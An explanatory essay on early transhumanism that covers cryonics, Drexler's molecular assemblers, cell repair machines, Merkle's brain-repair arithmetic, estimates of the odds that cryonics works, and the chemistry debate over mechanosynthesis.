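# Nanotechnology and intelligence augmentation as transhumanist routes to personal survival, and how they were weighed against artificial intelligence

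## Who were the early transhumanists, and what did they hope to survive?

Transhumanism is an intellectual and cultural movement whose members want to use technology to end ageing and to raise human physical and mental abilities well beyond their present limits. It has older roots, but it took its modern form between the mid-1980s and 2000, largely in California, among programmers, space enthusiasts, philosophy graduates and people who had already signed contracts to have their bodies frozen. Many of them hoped to avoid dying themselves. Some looked to molecular nanotechnology, in which molecule-sized machines would build and repair things, including human cells, atom by atom. Others looked to intelligence augmentation, which meant raising human intellectual ability through drugs, genetics, implants or closer work with computers. By 2000 a few had begun to compare both projects with the creation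 of artificial intelligence and to argue about which should come first.

Members of the transhumanist movement wrote much of this history themselves. The fullest chronology is *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and produced the first version of its Transhumanist FAQ. The association later became Humanity+, and the third version of the FAQ is now its *What is Transhumanism?*. The members' dates agree with those in *California Dreamin'*, by the outside historian Patrick McCray, where the accounts overlap. The members' judgements of how well the ideas had stood up need more caution.

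### Cryonics

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, printed *The Prospect of Immortality* privately in 1962, and Doubleday published it in 1964. Evan Cooper had put out a manuscript with the same idea slightly earlier, and founded the first cryonics organisation in 1964. Ettinger's book opens with the sentence "Most of us now living have a chance for personal, physical immortality," as quoted by bheater in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*. His argument combines the fact that a cold enough body stops decaying with the assumption that medicine, if civilisation lasts, will eventually learn to repair almost any damage, including old age and the harm done by freezing.

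Cryonics preserves a legally dead person at very low temperature, usually in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Jill Lepore's *The Iceman* recounts that the first freezing, in 1966, went wrong and the body was buried a few months later. In January 1967 a Californian group made the front pages by freezing James Bedford, a 73-year-old former psychology professor. Two early cryonics organisations then went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Bostrom found that two organisations still offered the full service in 2005, Alcor (founded in 1972) and the Cryonics Institute (founded in 1976).

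Most laboratory scientists do not expect anyone frozen after death to wake. Lepore reports the general view that a thawed corpse is mush. Cryonicists reply that they are trying to save the structure of the brain, and that a body's processes can restart later if enough of that structure survives. Revival would also require a tool that could repair the damage, and for two decades cryonicists could say very little about what it might be.

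### Nanotechnology, in two senses

K. Eric Drexler developed the idea of nanotechnology, which some transhumanists came to see as a route to personal survival. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, he worked for the physicist Gerard O'Neill on designs for space colonies. Like many space enthusiasts, he disliked the decade's talk of limits to growth. In 1981 he argued in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that designed proteins could lead to molecular machines, which could lead to better machines. He published *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers, in 1986. That year he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare the world for nanotechnology.

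The central device in the book is the assembler. It would have one or more computer-controlled robotic arms, far too small to see, that place reactive molecules exactly where a chemical bond should form. Step by step, the arms would build an object to atomic precision. The ribosome in living cells is a rough precedent. It follows genetic instructions to string amino acids together into proteins, but an assembler would work with a much wider range of materials. An assembler could also build another assembler, so Drexler's followers expected products to become very cheap once anyone had made the first assembler.

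This idea can be called "strong nanotechnology," a term the roboticist Rodney Brooks used for molecular machines that take raw materials apart atom by atom and copy themselves. His remarks appear in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Rod Brooks*. He was not recommending the idea, and he doubted that anyone yet knew whether physics permits such machines.

A separate name is needed because the meaning of "nanotechnology" has drifted. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of the book, Drexler (2023) contrasts "bulk technology", which handles atoms in large groups and includes everything from flint tools to silicon chips, with "molecular technology", which handles them individually. He used "nanotechnology" as a synonym for molecular technology. But a nanometre is just a billionth of a metre, and chemists and materials scientists did plenty of work at that scale that involved no assemblers,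 on particles, coatings, thin films and ever smaller transistors. When President Clinton announced a national programme of nanoscale research in January 2000, most of the money went to these researchers. According to McCray, the scientists and officials who designed the programme largely ignored Drexler. Humanity+ concedes that only a small part of the more than $600 million the US government spent in 2002 was directly relevant to assemblers. The size of the nanotechnology industry is therefore poor evidence about whether strong nanotechnology is getting closer.

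### Death as an engineering problem, with a deadline

Cryonicists were among the first to take up Drexler's ideas. Two years before *Engines* came out, Alcor's newsletter was already presenting "molecular engineering" as an answer to how revival might work. In May 1985 Drexler addressed a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe, in a talk later printed as *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985). He explained that he had started from an engineer's question about what future tools could do, rather than from a wish to live indefinitely, and that indefinite healthy life was one of the answers.

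This outlook made death from ageing seem repairable. According to Humanity+, few of our ancestors lived much past sixty or seventy, because infection, accident, hunger or violence killed them first, so natural selection did little to improve cellular maintenance. Damage then builds up faster than the body mends it, and organs fail. On that view ageing has no purpose and no fixed timetable. If disease and age are bad arrangements of atoms, a machine that can rearrange atoms inside a cell ought to be able to reverse them. This way of thinking came naturally to Silicon Valley's programmers, who, Peterson told McCray, loved the idea that "they could do with atoms what you can do with bits." But the argument only concerns what is possible, and people who are already ageing mostly need to know when it will happen.

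Humanity+, in wording that seems to date from about 2003, reports a common guess that the first assembler would be built around 2018, give or take a decade. A person who was 30 in 2003 would have been 45 in 2018 and 55 at the late end of the range. A person who was 60 would have been 75 or 85, and would probably have died before the assembler arrived if it took another ten years. Understandably, the questions in Hibbert, Eder and colleagues' *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* include when nanotechnology will be available and when the Singularity will occur. For the same reason, Humanity+ advises people to stay healthy, avoid needless risks, save money for future treatments, support the research and sign up for cryonics.

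Cryonics is the only item on that list that does not depend on a forecast of when the necessary technology will arrive. A frozen body keeps for millennia, so revival in 2340 would do as well as revival in 2040. The patient still depends on the storage company staying solvent until then, on society remaining intact, and on someone in the future wanting to revive them.

### The Extropians

Until the late 1980s, people interested in cryonics, space settlement, life extension and intelligent machines belonged to separate small groups. The philosopher Max More did much to bring them together. Born Max O'Connor in Bristol, More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate. In 1988 More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), gives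 the print run as 50 copies. Morrow had coined the word "extropy" that year as an opposite of entropy. An e-mail list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a first conference in 1994.

The group was always small. When Jim McClellan visited it in Los Angeles for *Up, up and away* (1995), the institute had about 360 paying members and another 500 people following its mailing list. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless most subscribers never joined the institute. The mailing list mattered more than its size suggests. Bostrom recalls that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and that the best discussions were well ahead of anything in print.

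A favourite subject was uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind on a computer. Someone would map the brain's network of neurons, either by cutting it into thin slices and imaging them under a microscope or by taking it apart with molecular machines, then combine the map with working models of each type of neuron and run the result on a very powerful computer. Philosophers disagree about whether this would produce the same person. Many transhumanists thought it would, provided that memories and character carried over and the earlier self had caused the later one. An uploaded person could keep backups and would have no body to age. One of the Extropians whom McClellan met that Sunday was planning on several bodies and several copies.

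Intelligence augmentation covered a much wider and more ordinary range of technologies, from memory drugs and wearable computers to genetic engineering and brain implants. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who called it "intelligence amplification", thought it might be a separate way for people to surpass human-level intelligence.

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), a statement of the group's creed, declares that "We challenge the inevitability of aging and death" but deliberately commits members to no particular technology. It lists fifteen developments that More expected to speed progress. Genetic engineering comes first, artificial intelligence tenth and molecular nanotechnology last, though nothing suggests that the order matters.

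The early Extropians were less open to differing views on politics. By Goertzel's account, the great majority were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and their doctrine held that a socialist could not be an Extropian. This bore on survival because More thought that governments were slowing research in areas that mattered. The tone had softened by October 1998, when More told the mailing list, in a message headed *Extropian Principles 3.0*, that a principle called "Open Society" had replaced the old "Spontaneous Order", a phrase with a strong free-market flavour. The World Transhumanist Association, founded that year, set out to include people of any political view. Its FAQ is noticeably further left. If enhancement widens inequality, Humanity+ suggests progressive taxation and publicly funded access, even to genetic enhancement. The sociologist James Hughes later argued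 for a "democratic transhumanism" with a large role for government in safety and distribution.

### The Singularity and seed AI

The disagreement over technology had larger consequences, and it depended on an idea older than the movement. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical change approaching some "essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for this. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a still better machine, and the process would repeat. Vinge combined these ideas in 1993 and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The Singularity, in this sense, is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge held that our existing models of the future would stop working after that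 point. Humanity+ fairly objects that a change can be very sudden and still be partly predictable, so the claim that nobody can see past it needs its own argument.

Goertzel wrote in September 2000 that prominent Extropians had different priorities. Max More cared most about life extension, and the roboticist Hans Moravec about robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the youngest, thought the best course was to build a computer smarter than people and let it solve ageing, nanotechnology and other problems. Yudkowsky proposed to do this with seed AI, a program of moderate intelligence that rewrites its own code repeatedly until it exceeds human ability. Discussion on Yudkowsky's mailing list led in 2000 to the Singularity Institute, which aimed to build a seed AI, and in *The Plan to Singularity* Yudkowsky argued for building one before nanotechnology arrived.

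### Whose survival?

"Survival" meant different things in all this, and the differences affect which technology looks best.

Survival most plainly meant one's own survival. More told McClellan that people who planned to leave for space should still care about the Earth's environment because they also planned to be around to come back to it: "It's not our children and grandchildren Extropians are worried about. It's ourselves." A cryonics contract serves this aim and little else, since it may save the person who signs it but does nothing for anyone else.

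Others wanted to save everyone now alive. Humanity+ estimates that 150,000 people die each day, and reasons that delaying life extension by a week would therefore mean about a million more deaths. The figure is right for deaths from all causes, but it slightly overstates how many a treatment for ageing would prevent, since some people die in accidents and wars. Anyone who accepts this argument will want the relevant research to go as fast as possible.

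Transhumanists also hoped that the human species would survive, which it could do even if every person now living died. The threat to the species is called existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a disaster that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become. Humanity+ thought it too optimistic to put the chance of such a disaster, before people could become "posthuman", below 20 per cent, and listed nanotechnology and AI among the likely causes. Not all transhumanists shared the aim of preserving the species. Moravec told an interviewer in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket" and that their fate mattered little in the long run, although Goertzel suspected that he was partly playing devil's advocate.

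One person could hold all three aims without noticing any conflict, so long as the same machines seemed likely to serve them all. The aims conflict once a technology that might save the living might also kill everyone. Humanity+ calls for "maximal speed" in one answer of the FAQ and for minimising existential risk in another, but never works out how many weeks of delay a given reduction in risk would be worth.

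## How was nanotechnology supposed to keep a person alive?

People who lived long enough would have machines inside their cells to undo the damage of age, and people who died too soon would be kept in cold storage until similar machines could repair them. Drexler set out both parts of this plan in three consecutive chapters of *Engines Of Creation*, and most later versions refine them. All the versions assume that assemblers can be built, which many chemists doubt.

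### Repair from inside the cell

If illness and aging are the result of misplaced atoms, medicine needs a tool that can put the atoms back. Drexler argued that neither surgery nor drugs could do this. Surgeons can see a problem and plan how to treat it, but a scalpel cuts indiscriminately through thousands of cells, and the surviving cells have to heal the wound. Drugs act on individual molecules, but they drift until they bump into the right one. A cell repair machine, about the size of a bacterium or a virus, would work on individual molecules under the direction of a computer. It would compare the contents of a cell with a stored description of healthy tissue and correct the differences.

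Drexler broke cell repair into five tasks and matched each with something living things already do. White blood cells travel through tissue and viruses get into cells, so a machine could reach the damage. Antibodies recognise particular molecules by touch. Digestive enzymes take molecules apart. Dividing cells build every molecule they contain, and the separated parts of some viruses reassemble themselves in a test tube. This is a good argument that each task is possible, but a weaker one that they can be combined. To cure what the body cannot, a repair machine would need to check cells against a complete plan of how they should look, and no organism does that.

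He also worked out whether the machines would be fast enough and whether they would fit inside a cell. Bacteria build a complete new cell in tens of minutes, and mammals in a few hours. Repair can hardly take vastly more work than building from scratch, so machines filling a few per cent of a cell should finish even extensive repairs in days or weeks. Cells have room for them, since brain cells keep working when the waste product lipofuscin fills more than a tenth of their volume. The machines would share a computer of about two cubic microns, 1/500 of a typical cell's volume, with enough memory to record the type and position of every large molecule in the cell.

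Drexler described how a machine could repair damaged DNA by comparing cells. Suppose that mutation has altered one letter in every million, at places that differ from cell to cell. The machine would read the same stretch of DNA in three cells and, at each position, keep the letter that at least two of them shared. This would fail only where two of the three had changed at the same spot, and Drexler put the chance of that at about one in a trillion for any given letter. A human genome has roughly three billion letters, so fewer than one corrected genome in a hundred would keep an error, and comparing five cells would make errors far rarer. The method does not work for a mutation that arose early in life and passed to many descendant cells, unless the machine also samples tissue that lacks it.

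Drexler thought that general-purpose repair machines would be easier to build than to program, because programming them would require knowledge of hundreds of kinds of cell and hundreds of thousands of kinds of molecule. Even if, as a pessimist might claim, the work would take human engineers a million years, he argued that an AI system a million times faster would do it in one. The nanotechnological route to survival therefore already included artificial intelligence in 1986, well before anyone in the movement ranked the two against each other. His calculation holds only if thinking is what limits the pace of research. Much of biology consists of waiting for cells to grow, which faster thinking would not speed up. Drexler did expect assemblers to provide much better instruments for studying cells first, which would help, though how much is unclear.

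With such machines, ageing becomes one more kind of damage to repair. Natural selection only weakly favoured preventing it. Drexler gave the example of a rat that put its energy into maintaining its body carefully instead of growing and breeding. A cat would probably kill it before it could benefit.

Drexler based his timetable on a reader aged thirty, whom life tables gave almost fifty more years, into the 2030s. He expected the medicine of 2010, 2020 and 2030 to extend that person's life into the 2040s or 2050s, when rejuvenation might be available. Someone who was thirty when the book came out turned seventy in 2026, and cell repair machines are still only theoretical. The timetable was always too slow for readers who were already sixty, so they needed a different plan.

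### Death as lost information

Drexler thought one kind of damage was beyond any machine's repair, the loss of memories when brain tissue is destroyed. After a stroke, repair machines might grow healthy new tissue in the gap, but he compared recovering the memories to restoring a tapestry from stirred ash. If the tissue's structure survived, the machines would have something to copy, even if the tissue had stopped working altogether.

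Present medicine must keep tissue functioning, because only functioning tissue heals. With repair machines, a doctor would only need to preserve the tissue's structure. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle turned this idea into a definition of death. Under the "information-theoretic" criterion in *The Molecular Repair of the Brain* (Merkle, 1994), a person is dead when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could restore them, even in principle. His example is a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working at once, but its files remain as magnetic patterns on the disk, and with enough effort a technician could recover them. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would make the files unrecoverable, and cremation likewise destroys the information in a brain.

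Doctors in 1890 and 1990 would have drawn the line between life and death in different places, but Merkle's line would have been the same in both years. Nobody can locate it for a particular patient, because that would require knowing which structures hold memory and how much damage they can take before their original arrangement can no longer be inferred. Merkle admitted that it was unclear how soon after the heart stops information begins to be lost. He thought the evidence supported, but did not prove, a margin of at least a few hours.

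Cryonics follows from this definition. Pausing life reversibly means stopping the body and later restarting it, and Drexler pointed out that we need to master only the first step. He guessed that repair and revival would take "three to ten decades" to develop. Background radiation would eventually harm a stored patient, but Merkle, in *Will Cryonics Work?*, calculates that a dose that is lethal today would take about 6,000 years to accumulate.

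An ordinary clinical trial could not settle the matter either, because researchers would have to freeze one group, treat another conventionally, and count survivors a century later. Merkle expects the control group to do badly, which is a fair reason for a dying person not to wait for proof. The long wait also means that cryonics companies cannot learn from their failures as surgeons do, because they have never seen an outcome.

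### What preservation does to a brain

Damage begins before cooling does. Merkle argued that it is slow, citing a study in which Kalimo and colleagues tried to pump fixative through the brains of five patients within half an hour of clinical death. In two patients, the fine structure of the cells was in excellent condition. In two more, pressure inside the brain kept the fixative out, so nobody could tell what condition the cells had been in. The fifth had already lost about four-fifths of the brain tissue to a fluid-filled cavity. Merkle reasonably took the first two cases as evidence that structure can survive after the heart stops, although the study could confirm this in only two of the five patients, all of whom were reached quickly.

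Freezing adds its own injuries. Ice usually forms between cells rather than inside them. It concentrates the salts in the remaining liquid and draws water out of the cells, whose membranes may then fail. Merkle reported that brain tissue can recover function after up to 60 per cent of its liquid has turned to ice, more than most organs can tolerate. Cryonics companies add antifreeze chemicals to limit the ice. At high enough concentrations, these chemicals prevent ice altogether and the tissue sets into a glass as it cools, a process called vitrification, but they are also poisonous at those concentrations.

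Biologists have since vitrified and revived whole organs, including rat kidneys and livers. The brain had been much harder. The best result so far, from a group in Erlangen, Germany, is reported in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026). The group began with slices of mouse hippocampus about a third of a millimetre thick, choosing this part of the brain because it is important for memory and its connections are well understood. They replaced much of the water with a mixture of solvents, cooled the slices to −196 °C, kept them as glass for up to a week and rewarmed them at roughly 80 °C a second. The neurons fired and signalled to one another again. They also showed long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection after intense stimulation, which most neuroscientists regard as part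 of how brains learn. In one pathway the connections strengthened by 38 per cent, against 58 per cent in fresh slices, a difference that could be due to chance.

The group then tried whole mouse brains, still in the skull. Their first attempts dried the brains out so badly that no signal could pass. The final procedure yielded usable tissue in one run out of three, and they took their measurements from slices of the successful brains. They did not revive a mouse or test whether anything a mouse had learned survived.

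This is somewhat encouraging for cryonics, because some of the tissue recovered function. That is a stricter test than Merkle's, which requires only that the structure remain legible. But the mice were healthy, whereas a cryonics patient has usually been dying for some time. A human brain is also about 3,000 times heavier than a mouse's, so it cools and warms far more slowly. German and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to large organs, and say that the implications for cryonics are limited. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, nobody has yet revived a complex animal after the full cryonics procedure.

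Another route preserves the brain's structure without trying to keep it functional. Laboratories fix brain tissue with aldehydes, chemicals that tie neighbouring proteins together and stop decay within minutes. According to *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (2026), fixed brains keep their shape for years in a jar, but antibodies gradually become less able to recognise the molecules in them. Plain freezing protects the molecules but risks ice damage to the cells. Combining the methods should give the best record of structure, and Drexler had recommended fixation followed by vitrification in 1986. A brain treated this way cannot be revived just by warming it, so the patient depends entirely on future repair or on somebody reading the structure into a computer.

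All of this helps only if the brain's structure holds the memories. There is decent evidence that memory does not need continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites patients whom surgeons cooled until electrical activity in the brain stopped, and avalanche survivors whose hearts had stopped in the cold. Many recovered with memory and personality largely intact. The review also cites research in which nematode worms showed signs of retaining long-term memory after cryopreservation, though these worms have only 302 neurons.

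Neuroscientists are split on whether a preserved brain would retain memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, and 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. They gave a median chance of 41 per cent that an ideally fixed and cooled brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, but there was little consensus, with answers clustering around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and one of the three researchers works for a foundation that promotes preservation. The question also covered only "at least some" memories, and retaining those would fall well short of preserving a person.

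Doctors were more doubtful. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), 334 American physicians considered a patient preserved within minutes, whose biopsies showed an intact brain down to the synapses. Their median estimate of the chance that enough of the person remained for revival to be possible was 25.5 per cent. These are opinions about an unanswered question, and I am not alone in finding an average of two opposed camps hard to interpret.

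### Merkle's arithmetic

Merkle asked whether, assuming the information in a brain survives, repairing the brain molecule by molecule would need an absurd number of machines or an absurd amount of time. He did not expect anyone to use his method. He wanted the simplest procedure that could be checked against known physics, because he reasoned that if a clumsy method would work, a better one certainly would.

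A brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ protein molecules and 2 × 10²³ lipids, the smaller molecules that form cell membranes. (It has far more water, which a machine can handle in bulk.) A ribosome takes about 10 seconds to make a typical protein. Merkle multiplied this by ten to allow for examining, repairing and moving each one, which gives 100 seconds per protein, and he allowed one second per lipid:

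(1.2 × 10²¹ × 100) + (2 × 10²³ × 1) = 3.2 × 10²³ machine-seconds

Finishing the work in 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, would take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ machines. At the size he assumed, they would weigh between 5 and 53 grams in total. A tenth as many machines could finish in thirty years. Even if the estimate were 10,000 times too low, half a tonne of machines could do the job from outside the brain.

In his procedure, the machines split the frozen brain into ever smaller pieces, recording where each piece came from, until they can identify every molecule on the exposed surfaces. A computer stores each molecule's type, position and orientation, which takes about 10²⁵ bits. It then works out how the healthy brain must have been arranged, and the machines rebuild it to that plan.

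Merkle allowed 10¹⁵ joules for the computing, roughly the output of a ten-megawatt power station over the three years. That would cost about $28 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, but he estimated less than $10,000 by assuming very cheap solar cells on desert land. With molecular computers using 10⁻²² joules per operation, the energy would be enough for 10³⁷ operations, which he equated with the raw computing power of ten trillion human brains working throughout the repair. Such computers would have to avoid erasing information in nearly all their operations, because each erasure uses about thirty times the energy allowed per operation at room temperature.

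The arithmetic holds up, and it answers the objection that a brain has too many molecules. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could write the program for the middle step, which has to deduce a healthy brain from a damaged one. Merkle's supporters answer that the brain is redundant. *Reading the Unreadable*, a newsletter essay by advocates of preservation, argues that axons and synapses follow biological rules, so a future computer could infer many missing pieces from the ones that remain. But rules that apply to all brains describe a typical brain, and a person's memories lie in how their brain differs from others. A program could therefore fill the gaps with details that are plausible but wrong.

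The amount of redundancy in the brain depends on which estimates one uses. Merkle cited an estimate that people hold only about 10⁹ bits in long-term memory. With some 10¹⁵ synapses, the brain would have about a million synapses for each bit. He also quoted a calculation that the cortex could store 10¹³ bits, at one bit per synapse. A brain that used all of that capacity would have no redundancy.

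A different objection came from within cryonics. Cryonics Archive's *Molecular Repair of the Brain*, a critique that borrows Merkle's title, argues that he overlooked how hard it is to do chemistry on stable molecules at temperatures where tissue is a glass, because ordinary reactions need heat. Merkle's paper does propose using tools with highly reactive tips to supply the energy by mechanical force, but nobody has shown that this would work on the mixture of molecules in a frozen cell. Alcor's *"Realistic" Scenario for Nanotechnological Repair of the Frozen Human Brain* (1991) had already suggested a less ambitious approach. Machines would replace the ice while the brain was very cold, mend large structures between about −100 and −30 °C, and leave much of the work inside the cells until the brain was warmer, when biological self-repair could help.

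### Freitas's robots

Robert Freitas, who has spent much of his career designing medical robots on paper, proposed specific machines to carry out the general idea. One of them, the chromallocyte, appears in *A Cryopreservation Revival Scenario Using Molecular Nanotechnology* (Merkle and Freitas, 2008). The robot would find a cell's nucleus, dock with it and extend an arm inside to replace old, damaged chromosomes with new ones. A person would need enough of these robots to visit every cell.

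Replacing chromosomes is simpler than Drexler's proofreading, since the robot does not have to find each error. But it may be too simple for the brain, because some neuroscientists suspect that chemical marks attached to DNA help store long-term memory. If they are right, a robot that replaced a neuron's chromosomes would have to copy these marks as well as the DNA sequence.

For frozen patients, Cryonics Archive's *Revival of Alcor Patients* describes "cryobots" about two microns across. They would tunnel through the blood vessels at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which would bring them within about 20 microns of every point in the brain. Most of the computing would happen outside the body so that the robots did not warm the tissue. Freitas's later book, *Cryostasis Revival*, proposes collecting the information, computing the repair and then carrying it out, three stages much like Merkle's.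 It lists 304 research projects, still to be done, that he thinks would bring the first revivals within reach.

### Would the same person wake up?

Someone might accept every calculation above and still doubt that the patient survives, because in Merkle's procedure there is a period when no brain exists, only a database and a great many sorted molecules. For patients who cared about keeping their original molecules, he offered to store these in a "filing cabinet" and put each one back. He plainly thought this unnecessary, and argued that anyone who believed new atoms would change their identity should also worry about eating, since food brings new atoms into the body.

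Our bodies replace their molecules all the time, and we do not think we have died. Merkle quoted Moravec's view that a person is a pattern and a process, so whatever preserves these preserves the person. But a living brain changes its parts gradually while it keeps working, unlike a brain that is taken to pieces. The pattern view also has an awkward consequence, because the database that allows one restoration would allow two. Both people would remember signing the cryonics contract, but they could not both be the one patient who signed it. A defender can reply that one restoration is survival as long as nobody makes a second, or that a successor with one's memories and character is all anyone should want. Neither reply will satisfy someone who thinks survival requires the same continuing brain.

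Such a person has reason to prefer having the cryobots repair the brain in place, which leaves its visible structure where it was. Merkle thought many people would probably want complete physical restoration rather than uploading. Incomplete repair raises the same question. A patient who woke with half their memories might be glad to have woken, or might be a stranger to everyone who had waited for them.

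### Multiplying the chances

Cryonicists have long tried to estimate the probability that cryonics will work. The magazine *Cryonics* (1989) presented an equation by Dale Warren, an associate member of Alcor, that multiplies together the chances of everything that has to go right. Warren modelled it on the equation astronomers use to estimate how many alien civilisations we might detect.

Suppose that revival requires six things. The brain must reach the cryonics team in good condition, the procedure must preserve the structures that hold memory, the storage company must keep the brain cold, society must stay intact, somebody must develop working repair machines, and people must choose to use them on this patient. If the steps are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the patient has a 26 per cent chance of revival. At 60 per cent each, the chance falls to 5 per cent.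 Few people could confidently say whether a given step deserves 80 or 60 per cent, so honest estimates of the overall chance can easily differ by a factor of five.

The published ones differ by much more. Gwern, an independent writer, has collected these:

| Source of estimate | Year | Chance that cryonics works |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Harris | 1989 | 0.2–15% |
| R. Mike Perry | 1989 | 13–77% |
| Robin Hanson | 2009 | about 6% |
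| Mike Darwin | 2011 | under 10% |
| Jeff Kaufman | 2011 | 0.2% |
| LessWrong readers (mean of about 1,100) | 2012 | 18% |
| Merkle | undated | over 85%, with conditions |

Someone who trusted the last figure could be patient about every other technology, so its conditions matter. Merkle assumes reasonably good preservation, no collapse of civilisation, and nanotechnology that arrives and reaches patients more or less as expected. The main remaining risk is that dementia has destroyed the memories beforehand, which he puts at around 10 per cent. If each of his three assumptions has an 80 per cent chance, the total falls to 44 per cent. At 50 per cent each it is 11 per cent, close to Hanson's and Darwin's estimates, so much of the apparent disagreement is about which risks to count.

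Merkle has a point about the multiplication. A storage company is unlikely to survive the collapse of society, so anyone who estimates the chance of each surviving separately and multiplies the two counts the same disaster twice. If those two steps in the example are really one, five steps at 80 per cent give 33 per cent instead of 26. Jeff Kaufman, blogging as jefftk in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, avoids the problem by estimating each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones went well. His figure for the company is the chance that it fails even though society does not. Multiplying is then correct, and his result is still the lowest in the table.

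Slow progress on repair machines also lowers the odds that storage will last long enough, because the storage company has to survive every year until the patient is revived. Drexler treated the date of revival as unimportant, but a company with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any one year would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting 30 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100. Alcor's survival since 1972 is reassuring, but other companies let their patients thaw in the early years.

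Drexler was most confident about the final step. He expected people in the future to be rich, revival to cost them little, and some of them to have relatives in storage. He thought doctors would start with the patients preserved by the best methods and work back to the earliest. People frozen in the 1960s and 1970s would then wait longest, and they would also have the worst damage and the fewest living relatives to ask for their revival.

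## Can strong nanotechnology be built?

Cell repair machines, chromosome-replacing robots and cryobots all depend on someone first learning to build things by moving molecules into place. Enthusiasts often conflated the claims that physics permits this, that engineers know a way to achieve it, and that it will happen soon. These claims need different evidence. A calculation can show that a machine would break no physical law, but someone still has to work out how to build it, and even a known method might take fifty years.

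### Chemistry with a robot arm

Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random. They get the product they want by choosing molecules that react mainly in one way. Drexler also wanted to choose where each reaction happens, using a method called mechanosynthesis, which carries a reactive molecule to one spot on a workpiece and presses it there.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) shows one of Drexler's schemes for adding carbon to a workpiece. An arm holds a tool with a highly reactive carbon fragment at its end and pushes the fragment into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where it attaches easily. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break half of the double bond between tool and fragment, and pulls away to break the other half. The arm drops the spent tool, collects a loaded one and moves to the next spot.

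All this depends on the tip being in the right place, and heat makes every part of the arm shake. At room temperature the shaking matters far more than quantum uncertainty, according to the encyclopedia AccessScience. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis, Drexler treated the arm as a spring:

σ² = kT / kₛ

Here σ is the typical error in the tip's position, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and kₛ is the arm's stiffness, meaning the force it takes to push the tip a given distance. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the dimensions of Drexler's arm. It is a stubby cylinder about 100 nanometres long and 35 wide, containing some four million atoms, with a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre. At body temperature, 310 K, this gives

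σ = √(1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 / 25) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.013 nanometres.

Bonded carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the arm would have to stray by twelve times its typical error to miss by one bond length. Either making the arm four times stiffer or cooling it to the temperature of liquid nitrogen would halve the error.

The tool is harder to make stiff than the arm because it has to be slender enough to reach the reaction site. Drexler estimated a sideways stiffness of only about 6 newtons per metre for a tool that pulls single hydrogen atoms off a surface. The arm and tool act like two springs joined end to end, which are softer together than either one alone. Their combined stiffness would be about 4.8 newtons per metre, with a typical error of 0.03 nanometres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the tip would stray by a full bond length about once in five million tries.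 Drexler suggested bracing the base of the tool, which he thought would raise its stiffness to 65 newtons per metre. The combined error would then fall to about 0.015 nanometres, and misses that large would practically never happen. But a wrong bonding site may be less than one bond length away, and then even the braced tool might not be stiff enough.

A popular account from the Foresight Institute gives the targets as a million operations a second for each arm, with one error in a trillion operations. At one atom per operation, an arm could place as many atoms as it contains in about four seconds. A gram of carbon has about 5 × 10²² atoms, so even that error rate would leave 50 billion of them out of place. The plan is therefore for machines to test every block of a million atoms before larger arms join the blocks. About one block in a million should fail.

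### What the chemists objected to

Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist with a chemistry degree, asked chemists at MIT about these ideas for *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990), and the *Whole Earth Review* printed Drexler's replies. Many of the scientists who saw Drexler's papers laughed at them, and others refused to comment.

Robert Silby, a chemistry professor, complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid parts when real ones vibrate and bend. Drexler answered that everything vibrates and machines work regardless, so what matters is how much. The spring calculation is a good answer for the position of the arm, but it does not cover the reaction itself, which depends on how electrons move, as Garfinkel pointed out. Drexler agreed that mechanical models describe molecular vibrations decently but not chemical reactions.

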